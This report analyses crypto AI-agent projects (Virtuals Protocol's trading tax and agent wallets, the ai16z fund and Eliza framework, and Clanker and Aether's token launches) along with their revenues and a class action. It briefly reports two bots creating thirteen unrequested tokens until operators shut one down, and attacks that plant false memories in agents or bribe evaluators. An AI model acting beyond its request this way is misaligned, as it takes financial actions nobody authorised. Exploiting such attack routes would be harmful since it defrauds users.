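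Creators can now choose among several variants. In one, called 60 Days, the founder's 70% share of the fee stays locked during a two-month trial, according to Coinspeaker's *Virtuals Protocol Debuts 60-Day Trial for Founders, VIRTUAL Shows Signs of Life*. If the founder decides not to continue, that money goes to a refund pool for holders. Coin Bureau warns that the refund may not cover what a buyer paid. In another variant, Occupy, buyers pay in a token that tracks a company's shares, and the creator's share of the fee drops to 30%.

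None of these rules gives token holders a share of the tax. Coin Bureau points out that a token carries no automatic claim on an agent's software, company or revenue, although Teng describes it as co-ownership of the agent. Holders received none of the platform's revenue in the 30 days to 7 October 2026. A project may promise more, but a buyer would have to check its contracts.

### What trading pays for

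Teng told Cerebral Valley that the tax solved the problem of developers having to pay for each run of a language model. On Virtuals, the money came out of the agent's wallet, which the tax funded, so developers could experiment without worrying about the bill.

At today's split, a creator's daily income from the tax is 0.7% of the day's trading volume. According to Decentralised.co, a newsletter that wrote about Virtuals in collaboration with the company, a coding agent costs about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day if it runs nonstop. A character that streams video all day would probably cost more.

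| Daily trading in the token | Tax at 1% | Creator's 70% | After $24 in running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000,000 | $50,000 | $35,000 | $34,976 gain |
| $3,430 | $34.30 | $24 | Break-even |
| $500 | $5 | $3.50 | $20.50 loss |

The agent's income from the tax depends on how much people trade its token, not on the work it does. It could post nothing for a week and still collect $35,000 a day if people kept trading. Sellers owe the tax too, so a panic can bring in as much as a rally. An agent with loyal customers would get nothing from the tax if nobody traded its token. Teng gives the example of an agent that charges $100 for a music video. Traders would have to exchange about $14,300 worth of its token for the tax to bring in the same amount.

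Developers have good reason to build agents that keep traders interested, whether or not the agents do anything useful. Luna's early payments show that this could work well.

### Luna's tips and commissions

Luna had more than 500,000 followers on TikTok when Virtuals issued the LUNA token. Teng recalls that Luna gained the ability to act on X a week after the token was issued, and control of a wallet a week after that. Solana Compass dates the X upgrade, which let the software post without human oversight, to 21 October 2024. Virtuals also published the software's running plans on a public website, where people could read the text in which the models chose the next step.

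The first tips followed on 26 October. According to the research firm Four Pillars, Luna's software sent LUNA to people who had put a wallet address in their X profiles. The address had to be on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. Coinbase's Brian Armstrong, who had just offered to help Truth Terminal with a wallet, was among those who praised the campaign. The price of LUNA rose sharply, and traders began buying the tokens of other agents on the platform, including Luna's former bandmates Iona and Olyn.

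In effect, Virtuals had run a promotional giveaway of a token it had issued. A language model may have picked the recipients, which was new, but a giveaway requires little judgement. The tips cost little compared with the attention they attracted, and that attention led to trades on which people paid tax.

Other payments went to people and programs that did something in return. Luna's software funded a drawing contest, and Teng says it paid people to paint graffiti of Luna. According to AMBCrypto, it paid another agent, STIX, 0.261 VIRTUAL for images, or about 40 cents at Pear's price. CryptoRank reports that it also got an agent named Byte to order a $30 pizza for Jesse Pollak, the developer who leads Base. These sums are trivial, but the payments showed that a program without a bank account could hire a stranger or another program. They were also all good publicity for Luna.

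When Shift Happens' *I interviewed Luna* (2025) also reports a $500 mural, though the price comes from Luna's own answer in the interview. The host introduced Luna as able to act "without any external human help". Luna rated its own autonomy at eight out of ten and said some elements were scripted. Later it said it could not start a task unless a person or a "trigger event" prompted it. A language model's description of itself is weak evidence because it may only repeat the model's instructions, but this last answer fits how such software normally works.

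The same interview contains three valuations. The host said the LUNA token had recently been worth more than $100 million, which is the paper value of all the tokens, most of them held by other people. The $17 million in the title, "an AI agent worth $17M", is probably the same measure at a lower price. The model's own figure for its net worth was about $1.2 million. Only this last figure was supposed to describe what Luna had to spend, and nobody in the conversation checked it.

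In December 2024 the blockchain company Story Protocol also announced that it was hiring Luna to run its X account for $365,000 a year, according to BlockBeats' *Annual salary of $365,000, Story Protocol hired an AI Agent* (2024). That is $1,000 a day, as much as the original tax would have brought in on $100,000 of trading. If Story paid in full, this was real income for a service. But the announcement also advertised Story, and a much cheaper program could have run the account, so the company was paying for Luna's fame, which came partly from Luna's token.

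### Who could sign for an agent's wallet

Teng has described control of the agents' wallets in three ways. He told Cerebral Valley that "agents control their funds freely", without the identity checks a bank would impose. In the Analyse Asia interview, he first said that developers can draw on an agent's wallet to cover their costs, and later that token holders control the agent's wallet and spending.

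The three statements might each describe part of the system. A model could choose the tips, a developer could withdraw expenses and holders could vote on larger plans. But a vote cannot move money unless someone with a key carries it out, and Four Pillars wrote in 2024 that the platform's treasury functions were not yet active. Luna was also Virtuals' own project, so whoever at the company ran its software could change its instructions or turn it off, and could almost certainly have made the wallet sign a payment that the model had not chosen. Teng's word "freely" also suggests little or no spending cap.

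The platform's current rules are clearer and put the human creator in charge. Virtuals Protocol's *EconomyOS integration guide* describes a wallet that "the agent's creator fully owns and controls". The wallet runs on the servers of Privy, a wallet software company. The creator holds the main authorisation key and attaches a second key, called a signer, to each machine on which the agent runs. The signer lets the agent's code make payments without approval for each one. If someone compromises a machine, the creator can revoke its signer and keep the wallet.

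Virtuals says it cannot withdraw the funds or change the wallet's signers. It calls the wallet non-custodial, which is fair from the creator's point of view, but the agent only has permission to use the wallet, and its creator can revoke that permission.

The guide lists spending limits, approved recipients and limits on the rate of payments as "coming soon". At least one type of limit seems to have been added since, because Privy tells developers to adjust the limit in the Virtuals console when "a spend guardrail blocked the transaction". Such a limit protects the creator from an agent that misbehaves, as long as the agent cannot access the console.

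### After the boom

The platform's income has fallen steeply. The table's figures up to 2025 come from the *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* page on DefiLlama, a site that tracks blockchain activity. The last figure comes from Coin Bureau, which also uses DefiLlama's data.

| Period | Fees paid on Virtuals |
|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | About $20 million |
| January to March 2025 | $19.5 million |
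| April to June 2025 | $10.76 million |
| July to September 2025 | $7.01 million |
| October to December 2025, incomplete | $8.36 million |
| 30 days to 7 October 2026 | $529,198 |

Three months at the latest rate would bring in about $1.6 million, or a twelfth of the fees in the first quarter of 2025. This comparison is rough because DefiLlama's methods differ somewhat between its pages.

Teng gave a much higher figure for the early weeks. On 20 December 2024, Cerebral Valley quoted him as saying that the platform had made close to $35 million in a month and a half and that agents owned almost 80% of that money. DefiLlama lists only about $20 million for the entire quarter. The gap may exist because DefiLlama counted some of the tax only when the platform paid it out, which would exclude money still held in a contract, or because the two sources valued taxes collected in volatile tokens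 differently. The roughly $28 million that Teng assigned to agents came mostly from a trading boom that soon ended.

By the latest figures, the tax can now support relatively few agents. The treasury kept $159,883, or 30%, of the $529,198, leaving about $369,000 for creators and others. At $24 a day per agent, that would run roughly 510 agents for the month. LeoDex's *Virtuals Protocol launches four modular token options for founders* counts more than 44,000 projects launched since October 2024. An equal split would give each a little over $8. In practice, a few popular tokens take most of the money and the rest get almost nothing.

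Other counts are lower. Alea Research reported more than 17,000 agent tokens in May 2025, and Virtuals spoke of 18,000 agents in February 2026. The counts may differ partly because they include different things, and none of them measures how many agents are still running. Decentralised.co says that 94% of the AI-agent tokens launched during the boom of early 2025 were pump-and-dump schemes, in which insiders talk up a token and sell it to latecomers, and that only 1.7% of tokens launched that year were still trading actively after 30 days. These figures cover more than Virtuals. Decentralised.co is a newsletter that was working with Virtuals, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the failures.

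VIRTUAL has lost value too. In mid-2026 DefiLlama valued the full supply of one billion at $437 million, or about 44 cents each, compared with $1.50 in Pear's example. This affects every agent on the standard route, because the pools hold VIRTUAL, not dollars. The 42,000 VIRTUAL that opens a pool was worth $63,000 at the earlier price and about $18,000 at the later one. An agent's token can therefore lose most of its dollar value even if nobody sells it.

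Virtuals remains by far the largest company of its kind. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents and blockchains, examined 13 projects with listed tokens and found that Virtuals accounted for about 90% of their combined market value. Most of the tokens for individual applications had a market value of less than $1 million.

### How agents hire each other

Virtuals' response to the decline in speculation is the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a set of smart contracts through which agents sell services to each other. The company says ACP has run in production for more than 18 months. But in May 2025, 17 months before Coin Bureau's review, Alea Research described it as live on a test network, which doesn't use real money.

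Suppose one agent needs a short video and has 20 USDC to spend. It searches a registry, finds an agent that makes videos and opens a job. The provider proposes a price. If the client accepts, it pays the money into escrow, where a smart contract holds it until the job is done. The provider delivers the video, and an evaluator, which can be the client or a third agent, checks it. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the provider. Otherwise, the client gets a refund.

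HOL's *Agent Profile Luna* shows that Luna joined this market as a seller. In its listing, Luna offers promotional campaigns for crypto tokens, with other agents producing memes, commercials and music videos.

ACP links an agent's token to its work for the first time. According to Blockworks, 60% of the fee for a job goes to the agent's team and 30% buys back the agent's token, so an agent with many customers would create some demand for its token. But buybacks are small when jobs are cheap, and clients can pay in USDC, so a large number of jobs would not necessarily create much demand for VIRTUAL.

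Escrow prevents a client from refusing to pay and a provider from taking the money without delivering, but it leaves the evaluator with a great deal of power. *Tempting the Agent* and other recent papers treat this power as a central weakness of agent markets, and *SoK*, the survey of agents in commerce, describes four ways to exploit it. A provider can bribe the evaluator. An attacker can register many evaluators to improve the odds that a client picks one of them. The same person can secretly run the provider and the evaluator. An attacker who sees a job on the public ledger can also rush in a transaction that assigns a malicious evaluator.

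A smart contract cannot judge whether a video is good, so it has to accept the evaluator's verdict. A track record helps, but *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that a good reputation also lets an agent steal more, because clients trust it with larger sums. The networks it examines do not necessarily tie each agent to a verified person or company, so a cheat can abandon a ruined identity and start again, and one person can fill every role in a job.

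### Is anyone buying?

Tiger Research argues that Virtuals' main work is giving agents the means to identify themselves, pay and trade, and that people mistake it for just another launchpad. Virtuals' preferred evidence is "agentic GDP", or aGDP, which ChainCatcher put at more than $479 million in 2026. Unlike national GDP, which counts the value of what a country produces, aGDP counts money that passes through agents, and can include trades and payments between them. Two agents could raise it by sending the same $100 back and forth without producing anything.

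Agents' reported revenue is a better measure, and it is less than 1% of that figure. By 7 October 2026, the platform's own dashboard showed $4.08 million from 2.28 million completed jobs, or $1.79 a job. Coin Bureau says nobody has audited these totals. Over 18 months, the revenue averages about $227,000 a month, which is substantial next to the $369,000 left over from the most recent month's fees. Services may therefore matter to agents now in a way they did not in 2024.

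Most customers seem to come from the crypto world. One agent, Ethy AI, which automates blockchain transactions, did almost half of all the jobs, at an average of 52 cents each. The other two agents that Coin Bureau singles out, Axelrod and Otto, sell trading and market intelligence. They are paid for a service, but demand for it would probably shrink if trading did.

Subsidies make agents' reported earnings harder to interpret. In February 2026, Virtuals announced a scheme that could pay agents up to $1 million a month. If it paid out in full, agents would receive more in five months than the total earnings shown on the dashboard. SalesTechStar's *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*, a press release, presents the scheme as the start of a broad market in tasks such as software development and financial modelling. Rewarding sales also gives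 developers a reason to buy from themselves. Public data does not show how many customers come back, or how many would do so without the rewards.

DefiLlama's independent figures cannot settle this, since they cover the trading tax and launch fees but not sales of services. They do show that fees were highest in the two quarters before Alea Research found ACP on a test network. Speculation had made Virtuals big before its agents had a working market in which to hire each other, which weakens the claim in *Toward Web 4.0* that the company's dominance is partly due to ACP. The survey also cites research by Mafrur, which found that most AI projects' tokens are used mainly for speculation.

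The most promising case of outside demand is Felix Craft, which Decentralised.co describes as an AI-only company that sells information products online. It has taken in $200,000 in total and makes more from its products than from trading in its token. The $200,000 is revenue before costs, and the figure comes from an article written with Virtuals. Still, buyers did not need to own any cryptocurrency or know that the seller was an AI, and they could keep buying the products if the token became worthless.

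## ai16z, the investment fund said to be run by an agent

ai16z was an investment fund on Solana whose founder, the programmer Shaw Walters, said that an AI agent would manage it. It opened on 24 October 2024. The agent, Marc AIndreessen, imitated Marc Andreessen, the investor who had sent Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin. The fund's name was a pun on a16z, the usual abbreviation for Andreessen's firm, which had no part in the project. A token on Virtuals carries no automatic claim on any assets, but ai16z's buyers pooled their money in a treasury and could expect a share of whatever it held when the fund closed.

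### The sale

Walters raised the money on Daos.fun, a site for setting up small crypto funds. The site is named after decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, groups that pool money and use tokens to vote on how to use it, but one person controlled each fund on Daos.fun. According to blocmates' *A beginner’s guide to daos.fun*, a fund's creator had a week to collect SOL from the public, with everyone paying the same price. The creator then took charge of the money, and the fund's token began trading. Solana Compass' *DAOs.fun* explains that the creator traded through a smart wallet until the fund expired, when holders could destroy their tokens in exchange for a share of the fund's assets. ai16z's expiry date was 24 October 2025.

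The sale brought in about 420.69 SOL, then worth roughly $75,000. Walters later told the podcast Bankless that it sold out in 20 minutes, before he could buy any tokens himself. ChainCatcher's translation of the interview, *Dialogue with ai16z founder Shaw* (2024), gives the target as 4,420 SOL, which is probably a mistake. In ai16z's recap of its first week (2024), a buyer called Elijah says that 80 SOL bought 17% of the tokens, and 80 SOL is 19% of the smaller sum but under 2% of the larger one.

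Within days, Andreessen posted a screenshot of the bot's profile with the words "GAUNTLET THROWN". The token's market capitalisation briefly hit $96.6 million before falling by almost half, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). The fund held about $1 million, so buyers at the peak were paying about $97 for each dollar of assets.

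Most of that $1 million was in degenai, the token of Degen Spartan AI, an earlier bot by Walters. Much of the treasury seems to have come from gifts. According to the recap, somebody sent the fund a large amount of degenai, and the makers of an unofficial Marc AIndreessen coin gave it 4.2% of theirs. Elijah, who had ended up with far more of the fund than intended, promised 11% of all ai16z tokens to a separate pot for developers, worth $5.5 million on paper at a market capitalisation of $50 million.

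### The marketplace of trust

A language model trained on Andreessen's writings has no information about new memecoins. Walters wanted holders to supply it and the agent to assess which holders were reliable. ai16z (2024) called this a "marketplace of trust" in its launch statement, *Introducing ai16z*.

A holder with enough tokens would be able to chat with the agent and recommend a coin by sending its contract address and a confidence level. The agent would simulate buying the coin and then track its price. The adviser's trust score would rise if the tip made money and fall if it lost money. ElizaOS's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), the project's notes on a public question session, adds that a failed tip would lower the score far more if the adviser had been confident than if they had been hesitant. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a public leaderboard would show them out of 100, according to a copy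 of the project's documentation titled *Marc AIndreeson*. Eventually the agent would buy with real money, giving more weight to advisers with good records.

The agent would also weigh advice by how many ai16z tokens the adviser held. The launch statement presents this as protection against manipulation, since an attacker would have to buy a large stake to gain influence. But it also meant a rich holder with poor judgement could outweigh a good trader with few tokens.

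Good simulated results can also mislead, because simulated purchases don't move the market as real ones do. Suppose a coin's liquidity pool contains $100,000 and an adviser who already owns some of the coin recommends it. If the agent spends $50,000, the constant-product formula raises the price to 2.25 times the old price, while the agent pays 1.5 times the old price on average. The adviser can then sell at the higher price. The adviser's score would suffer once the coin fell back, but someone could build up trust with honest tips and then exploit it with one profitable lie. Walters acknowledged to Bankless that people might abuse the system, but said the loss of credibility would deter them. The documentation lists collusion and gaming among the risks, and suggests moderation and software that looks for unusual patterns.

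### How much of it ran without people

The launch statement said the fund would have "a high degree of autonomy" even in its early stages, and its page on Daos.fun described it as "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen". The project's working notes from the same week describe a much less advanced system. On 27 October, the agents were running on test servers and developers' own computers. They would trade real assets only after technical tests and then a period of simulated trading. According to the week-one recap, AI Marc should itself be able to act on the blockchain, "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf".

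Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that people made all the trades on Daos.fun and that a human held the private keys. The article cites no inside evidence and wrongly reports the token's market value as the fund's assets. But its main claim is consistent with the project's notes and with the rules of Daos.fun, which put the creator in control of the money. Sealing the key so that no person could use it was only a long-term goal.

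By December, Walters was telling Bankless that AI Marc was trading. He said the agent was in closed testing and managed about $8 million in 800 different tokens. The documentation suggests that this trading involved much less judgement than "managed" implies. The marketplace of trust was virtual at first and controlled no real tokens. The live trades in the documentation were part of a "liquidation phase", in which software sold the fund's holdings according to fixed rules. If less than $500,000 of a token changed hands in a day, the software sold at most $500 of it at a time, at least five hours apart. For busier tokens, it waited for a purchase and then sold an amount equal to 20% to 40% of it. It spent 70% of the profits on ai16z tokens and had bought more than 200,000 of them.

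These are reasonable rules for selling hundreds of thinly traded gifts without pushing their prices down sharply, though at $500 every five hours, a $100,000 holding would take about six weeks to sell. A short script can follow the rules without a language model, so a program that does this is a trading bot rather than a crypto agent. The rules also created steady demand for the fund's own token, which helped everyone who already held it, including the project's members.

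The ledger does not show how many of the fund's later decisions the model made. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of investment agents, examined ai16z's treasury and could not verify whether software or a person had initiated its transactions. The model may have chosen some trades in 2025, but there is no good public evidence that it did, and the people who ran the fund could move the money without it.

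### The Eliza framework

AI Marc ran on a framework called Eliza, later ElizaOS, which Walters had published for anyone to copy. A framework is a ready-made structure for a certain kind of program, so a developer only has to write the parts that differ. *Eliza* (Walters, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this one works.

The developer begins with a character file, a structured text file that contains the agent's biography, knowledge and writing style and specifies which language model and social media accounts it should use. Replacing this file can give the agent a different persona without any change to the rest of the program. The runtime, which keeps the agent running, stores messages in a database that serves as the agent's memory and retrieves the relevant ones when a new message arrives.

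The model works with three kinds of component. Providers add current information to the prompt, such as the time, market prices or a wallet's balance. Actions are the tools the model can request, such as trading a token or generating an image. Evaluators examine a conversation and save facts or progress towards a goal. Developers package these components as plugins, and they give an agent access to a blockchain by installing the plugin for that blockchain.

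With the Solana plugin, a swap follows much the same steps as the Uniswap request that Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues describe. The model chooses an action named EXECUTE_SWAP. Alternative names for the action, including TRADE_TOKENS, help the system recognise requests that are worded differently. The plugin can also calculate how much SOL to spend based on whether conviction is none, low, medium or high, with none giving an amount of zero.

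The paper's swap example ends with the trust check. In a working agent, the plugin then requests a suitable trade from Jupiter, a Solana service that finds the best price across exchanges, and signs the resulting transaction with the wallet's private key.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) explains that ElizaOS keeps keys and passwords in the plugins that need them, where the model has no access to them, and its experiments confirmed that this separation worked. A user therefore cannot get the model to print the private key. The model can still request a foolish transaction, which the plugin will sign if its checks allow it, and the paper shows that attackers could mislead agents by planting false memories. Whoever runs the server can also get the key. Walters and colleagues present this control as an advantage, stressing that every part of Eliza is an ordinary program "under the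 full control of its user". That is useful in a developer's tool, but it is the opposite of the agent-run fund that ai16z advertised.

The paper also makes modest claims about what Eliza could do in January 2025, the month the fund's token peaked in value. It divides a crypto agent's abilities into three levels, from basic (creating a wallet and making transfers) to advanced (planning and carrying out a task without human intervention), and places Eliza between basic and intermediate. On GAIA, a test of general tasks such as web research, three Eliza agents voting together scored 19.42%, compared with 29% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same table.

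### Why the free code mattered more

The fund could give one agent a treasury, and the framework, Eliza, let anyone build another agent for the cost of running it. Walters told Bankless that Eliza was not technically outstanding and that its main attraction was practical. X charged $5,000 a month for the official connection that a busy bot would need, and Eliza avoided the fee by accessing X the way a web browser does. It was also written in TypeScript, which most web developers already knew.

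Developers adopted the framework quickly. About 400 people starred it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the first week. By mid-December it had 3,300 stars and 880 forks (copies under other users' accounts). By 16 January 2025, it had more than 3,100 forks and 350 contributors, according to OAK Research's *A closer look at Ai16z (AI16Z)* (2025). OAK Research says that most AI agents in the crypto market used the framework by then, and that the team had quickly realised the framework had more room for growth than the fund.

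The number of agents with wallets is harder to establish. OAK Research counts every fork as a developer who has built an agent, but programmers also fork a project to suggest a correction or look around, and they can download the code without forking it. Yu and colleagues found more than 90 plugins in ElizaOS's registry and point out that an agent without a trading plugin cannot trade. Outsiders usually cannot see which plugins an agent has. The study analysed only seven ElizaOS agents with a known treasury, a token and visible trades. That is far fewer than 3,100, though the study was not a full census.

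Walters and colleagues write that projects building agents with ElizaOS had a combined market capitalisation of more than $20 billion by 1 January 2025. This adoption figure is even less informative, because it measures the value of the projects' tokens, not the assets in their agents' wallets. The treasuries of the six other ElizaOS agents studied by Yu and colleagues add up to about $4.2 million, with each counted at its own peak.

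Even so, the framework made it much easier to give an agent money. Marino and Juels mention a ready-made "Token Launcher" agent that issues memecoins, manages their liquidity and runs viral campaigns. In April 2025, Walters's company, Eliza Labs, opened auto.fun, a site for building agents without writing code. Jaupi writes in *Eliza Labs Launches ‘No-Code’ Platform for Creating AI Agents* that a user picks a template such as "yield optimizer", explains the job in plain English and connects a wallet if the agent needs one. Developers who ran their own copies of the framework chose their own models and held their own keys, so their agents could keep running whatever happened to ai16z.

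### The treasury and the token

According to Yu and colleagues, the fund's treasury peaked at $22,963,939 and the token's market capitalisation at about $2.72 billion. The token reached that peak in early January 2025, at a price of about $2.47 according to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. With 1.1 billion tokens in existence, the treasury at its peak held about two cents of assets per token.

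Even the two cents were partly circular, because the treasury's three largest holdings were ai16z itself, degenai and a token called fxn. When enthusiasm for the project raised the prices of ai16z and degenai, the fund's assets grew on paper without any successful trades. On the fund's website, ElizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents* described its investment areas as "Memes, for now."

In January 2025 ai16z became ElizaOS, after Andreessen Horowitz demanded a new name. By April its token had fallen to around $0.13, giving it a market value of nearly $145 million. The project's website still listed assets of more than $25 million. That figure was probably out of date, because the site had shown the same one at the time of the rebrand and it was slightly above the highest value that Yu and colleagues measured.

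On 30 November 2025, Yu and colleagues found $138,957 in the treasury, a fall of more than 99% from the peak. Small tokens had collapsed in price, but that may not explain the whole loss. The fund's expiry date had passed in October, and Eliza Labs was moving holders to a new token, ELIZAOS, so the team may also have transferred assets elsewhere. The study reports a large overall profit for the treasury, but that figure doesn't show where the money went, because the method counts any fall in a wallet's balance as a sale at that day's price, even if somebody only moved the tokens to another address.

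| Date | Assets in the fund | Token's market value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2024 | About $1 million | $96.6 million at its highest, then about $50 million | The Block |
| January 2025 | $23.0 million (the treasury's own peak) | $2.72 billion | Yu and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Over $25 million, by the project's count | Nearly $145 million | Jaupi |
| 30 November 2025 | $138,957 | Not given | Yu and colleagues |

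Two thirds of the 323,320 wallets that Yu and colleagues examined lost money on the token, and the median result across all of them was a loss of $3.93. About a quarter made a profit, and the top 1% of these, 844 wallets, took 83.6% of the gains. These returns depended on when people bought and sold the token, and had little to do with how well anyone managed the treasury.

The Eliza team was blunt about the original idea, telling the same researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialist information. This admission carries some weight because the team had good reason to say that the technology worked. The team still wanted a marketplace of trust, but now described it as a place where people would contribute what they knew and agents would return useful advice. In the study's interviews, the Virtuals team also credited the success of agents to their developers'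 knowledge of trading.

### The class action and the settlement

In April 2026, Burwick Law filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York. According to ClaimDepot, the plaintiff is Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, and the defendants are Walters, Eliza Labs, the DAO, Sebastian Quinn-Watson and 50 unnamed parties. The proposed class included everyone who had bought the token since its launch. The complaint identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses, about 2% of the roughly 215,000 implied by Yu and colleagues' figures.

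The plaintiffs' central allegation was that the project had advertised an autonomous fund under an independent agent while Walters and other insiders controlled it. ClaimDepot's summary of the complaint cites the Protos report in support. It also describes allegations unrelated to AI. In November 2024, Walters said publicly that the project would not create a new coin, though he had allegedly been working on one for at least two weeks. When the coin, ELIZA, appeared on 19 November, an older token called eliza lost about 87% of its value. According to the complaint, a wallet linked to one of the fund's managing partners sold just before the announcement.

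Another allegation concerned the move to ELIZAOS in late 2025, which increased the supply from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion. Existing holders needed ten new tokens for each old one to keep their share of the supply. According to the complaint, they received about six, or 60% of the new supply, and the rest went to private investors, team members and entities that the defendants controlled. In its first week, the project had assured holders in a recap that Walters could not create more tokens on his own and that the DAO community was in full control of the token.

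The claim about human control is plausible for the fund's first weeks because, according to the project's notes, live trading had not begun. Walters could also have cited those notes in his defence, since any buyer could have read them. A court would have had to weigh them against the much bolder promises on the fund's page. The alleged insider sales are harder to judge because proving them requires linking anonymous wallets to particular people.

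No court decided whether the claims were true. In early August 2026, Walters announced a settlement with a group of holders, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). "Their claim was ridiculous," he wrote, "but we didn't have the capital to legally fight it." The team handed over the remaining treasury and its other available funds. The settlement does not establish that the defendants deceived anyone or that the claims were ridiculous, because a defendant without money may have to settle a strong case or a weak one.

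Walters declared the token dead and said the project's foundation was closing and there would be no further support or buybacks. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's market value at about $305,000 and reported that Walters owned none of the tokens. He kept the rights to Eliza and said he would start again with the open-source software and never attach a token to it.

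## Clanker and Aether: tokens created by agents on request

Clanker is an account on the social network Farcaster that creates a token when somebody asks for one in a post. The engineer Jack Dishman and a developer known as Proxy launched it on 8 November 2024, two weeks after ai16z opened. The same day, an AI agent named Aether asked Clanker for a token called Luminous, or LUM. A week later, LUM's paper value was about $80 million. A person had suggested the token, but software chose its name and put it on the market, whereas Truth Terminal had only endorsed a coin that somebody else had made.

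### How a post becomes a token

A user tags Clanker in a post and gives a name, a ticker and, optionally, an image. Clanker's software passes the text to Claude, which drafts a reply. If the reply contains a deployment command with the token's details, ordinary code calls a smart contract on Base that creates the token. If the request is unclear, the bot asks questions, according to Clanker's *Deploying a Token*. The model only has to extract the token's details from a loosely worded post. Clanker now also has a website where users can enter these details in a form, which needs no language model.

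Clanker's *Legacy Deployments* describes what the early 2025 versions did next. The contract created 100 billion tokens and, unless the creator reserved some, put all of them into a new Uniswap pool. It set the starting price so that the whole supply was worth 10 WETH (a token that represents ether one for one). Nobody had to deposit any ether. The contract then transferred the pool position to a second contract, which had no withdrawal function, so neither the creator nor Clanker could remove the liquidity.

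The pool works much like pump.fun's curve, pricing tokens as if it already held 10 WETH. Once buyers have paid in W WETH, before fees, the paper value of the whole supply is

(10 + W)² / 10 WETH.

Buyers who pay in 90 WETH therefore raise the tokens' total paper value to 1,000 WETH. They then hold 90% of the tokens, worth 900 WETH at the last price, but if they all sold, they would get back only their 90 WETH, less fees.

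Traders also pay a fee on each trade, typically 1% in those versions. On 26 November 2024, Proxy announced that creators could soon claim 40% of the fees on their tokens, as Haig reported in *Clanker Gives Rise To AI Memecoin Boom On Base*. Clanker's *LpLockerv2* describes a later split, with 20% for Clanker and 80% shared between the creator and the app or website used to launch the token. In the current version, creators receive their whole fee by default, and Clanker charges traders an additional 20% of that fee.

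For a token requested on Farcaster, the creator's share of trading fees goes to the wallet linked to the account that posted the request, according to Clanker's *FAQ*. Anyone can trigger the payout. An agent with a Farcaster account can therefore receive fees even if it has no ether for gas and its developer never set up a way for it to earn money.

### The launch of LUM

Aether's creator, Martin, co-founded Higher, an online community with its own token. On 8 November, a user called naaate asked Aether to think of a token name, symbol and image, "and then deploy it by tagging @clanker". Aether proposed Luminous, "a token that represents the collective brilliance of human-ai collaboration", and tagged Clanker. The token appeared at 22:10 UTC, according to the timeline in *Sorry, I set off the AI agents*, by the Farcaster user ting. Clanker had created its first token, CLANKER, less than an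 hour and a half earlier.

In *Lum*, a personal history of the token, naaate writes that there was no grand plan. He made the suggestion while only half paying attention, and Clanker created a different token, Cosmic Meme, before Aether had come up with its own.

Other accounts made the launch sound much more independent. Chase B (2024), in *How did two unmonitored AI agents create the LUM token*, describes a token launched "with no human involvement at any stage", but also quotes naaate's request. A person decided there should be a token and told Aether which tool to use. Aether chose the name and wrote the post that triggered Clanker's code to launch the token. Martin had also contributed by giving Aether the Higher community's ideals, which naaate credits for the name.

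### Thirteen tokens in 28 minutes

A few hours later, the two bots created more tokens without anyone asking. ting had found their disagreement about collaboration funny and quoted it in a post, which set off more than 100 replies between the bots. Aether insisted that Clanker was a paradox, while Clanker insisted that it existed only to deploy tokens. The argument led them to create a token named PARADOX at 01:10 UTC on 9 November. By 01:38 they had created twelve more, including WISDOM, PURPOSE and ENLIGHTENMENT.

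Clanker's operators had to shut the bot down to end the loop. Aether's requests for DENY, REVELATION and TRUTH produced no tokens. Martin learned what his agent had done only afterwards.

These tokens are better evidence than LUM that agents can issue tokens on their own initiative, but they aren't evidence of a plan to make money. The bots were answering each other's posts as they would have answered anyone's. According to ting, Aether tried several times to end the conversation but kept replying. A limit on the number of tokens per account would have contained the problem. Instead, a person had to notice it and switch off a server, and the thirteen tokens stayed on the blockchain.

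### What LUM was worth and what Aether received

LUM peaked at $81.51 a token on 15 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Luminous price*. The supply was one million tokens, so the paper value was $81.5 million. Haig gives a lower peak of $56.5 million on 23 November, perhaps because his data source started tracking the token later. Bankless reported a value of $80 million within the first week, which supports the higher figure.

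In late November 2026 all the LUM in existence was worth about $163,000, a fall of 99.8%. CoinMarketCap counted almost 153,000 holders, so the average holding was worth about a dollar. It recorded no trading in the previous 24 hours.

Aether's income from LUM was a share of trading fees. naaate says the Clanker fees went to Aether but gives no amount. A 40% share of a 1% fee is $4,000 on every $1 million of trading.

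Aether already had money from other sources. Bankless' *Farcaster*, an earlier article, put Aether's treasury at close to $150,000 and attributed this to donations, subscriptions and sales of NFTs (digital collectibles). People had collected one of these NFTs more than 466,000 times. Aether had also offered 59 bounties, worth just over $1,600 in total, for tasks such as making art.

Aether could start a payment by posting. After ting published the timeline, Aether offered a reward of 100 HIGHER, the community's token, then tagged a payment bot with the amount and recipient. None of these sources establishes who held the key to Aether's wallet. Martin supplied the model's instructions and background knowledge, so he could at least change what it would try to buy.

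### Clanker's fees and its sale to Farcaster

Users had created more than 3,500 tokens by late November 2024 and about 167,000 by March 2025. Traders have paid $92.9 million in fees on Clanker tokens, according to DefiLlama, but monthly fees have risen and fallen sharply.

| Month | Fees paid by traders |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | $13.76 million |
| April 2025 | $0.90 million |
| October 2025 | $6.05 million |
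| February 2026 | $22.39 million |
| March 2026 | $1.46 million |
| October 2026 | $1.15 million |

DefiLlama estimates Clanker's own share of the total at $15.5 million. This is probably too low, because DefiLlama assigns Clanker a sixth of the fees in every month, even the early months when creators could claim at most 40%.

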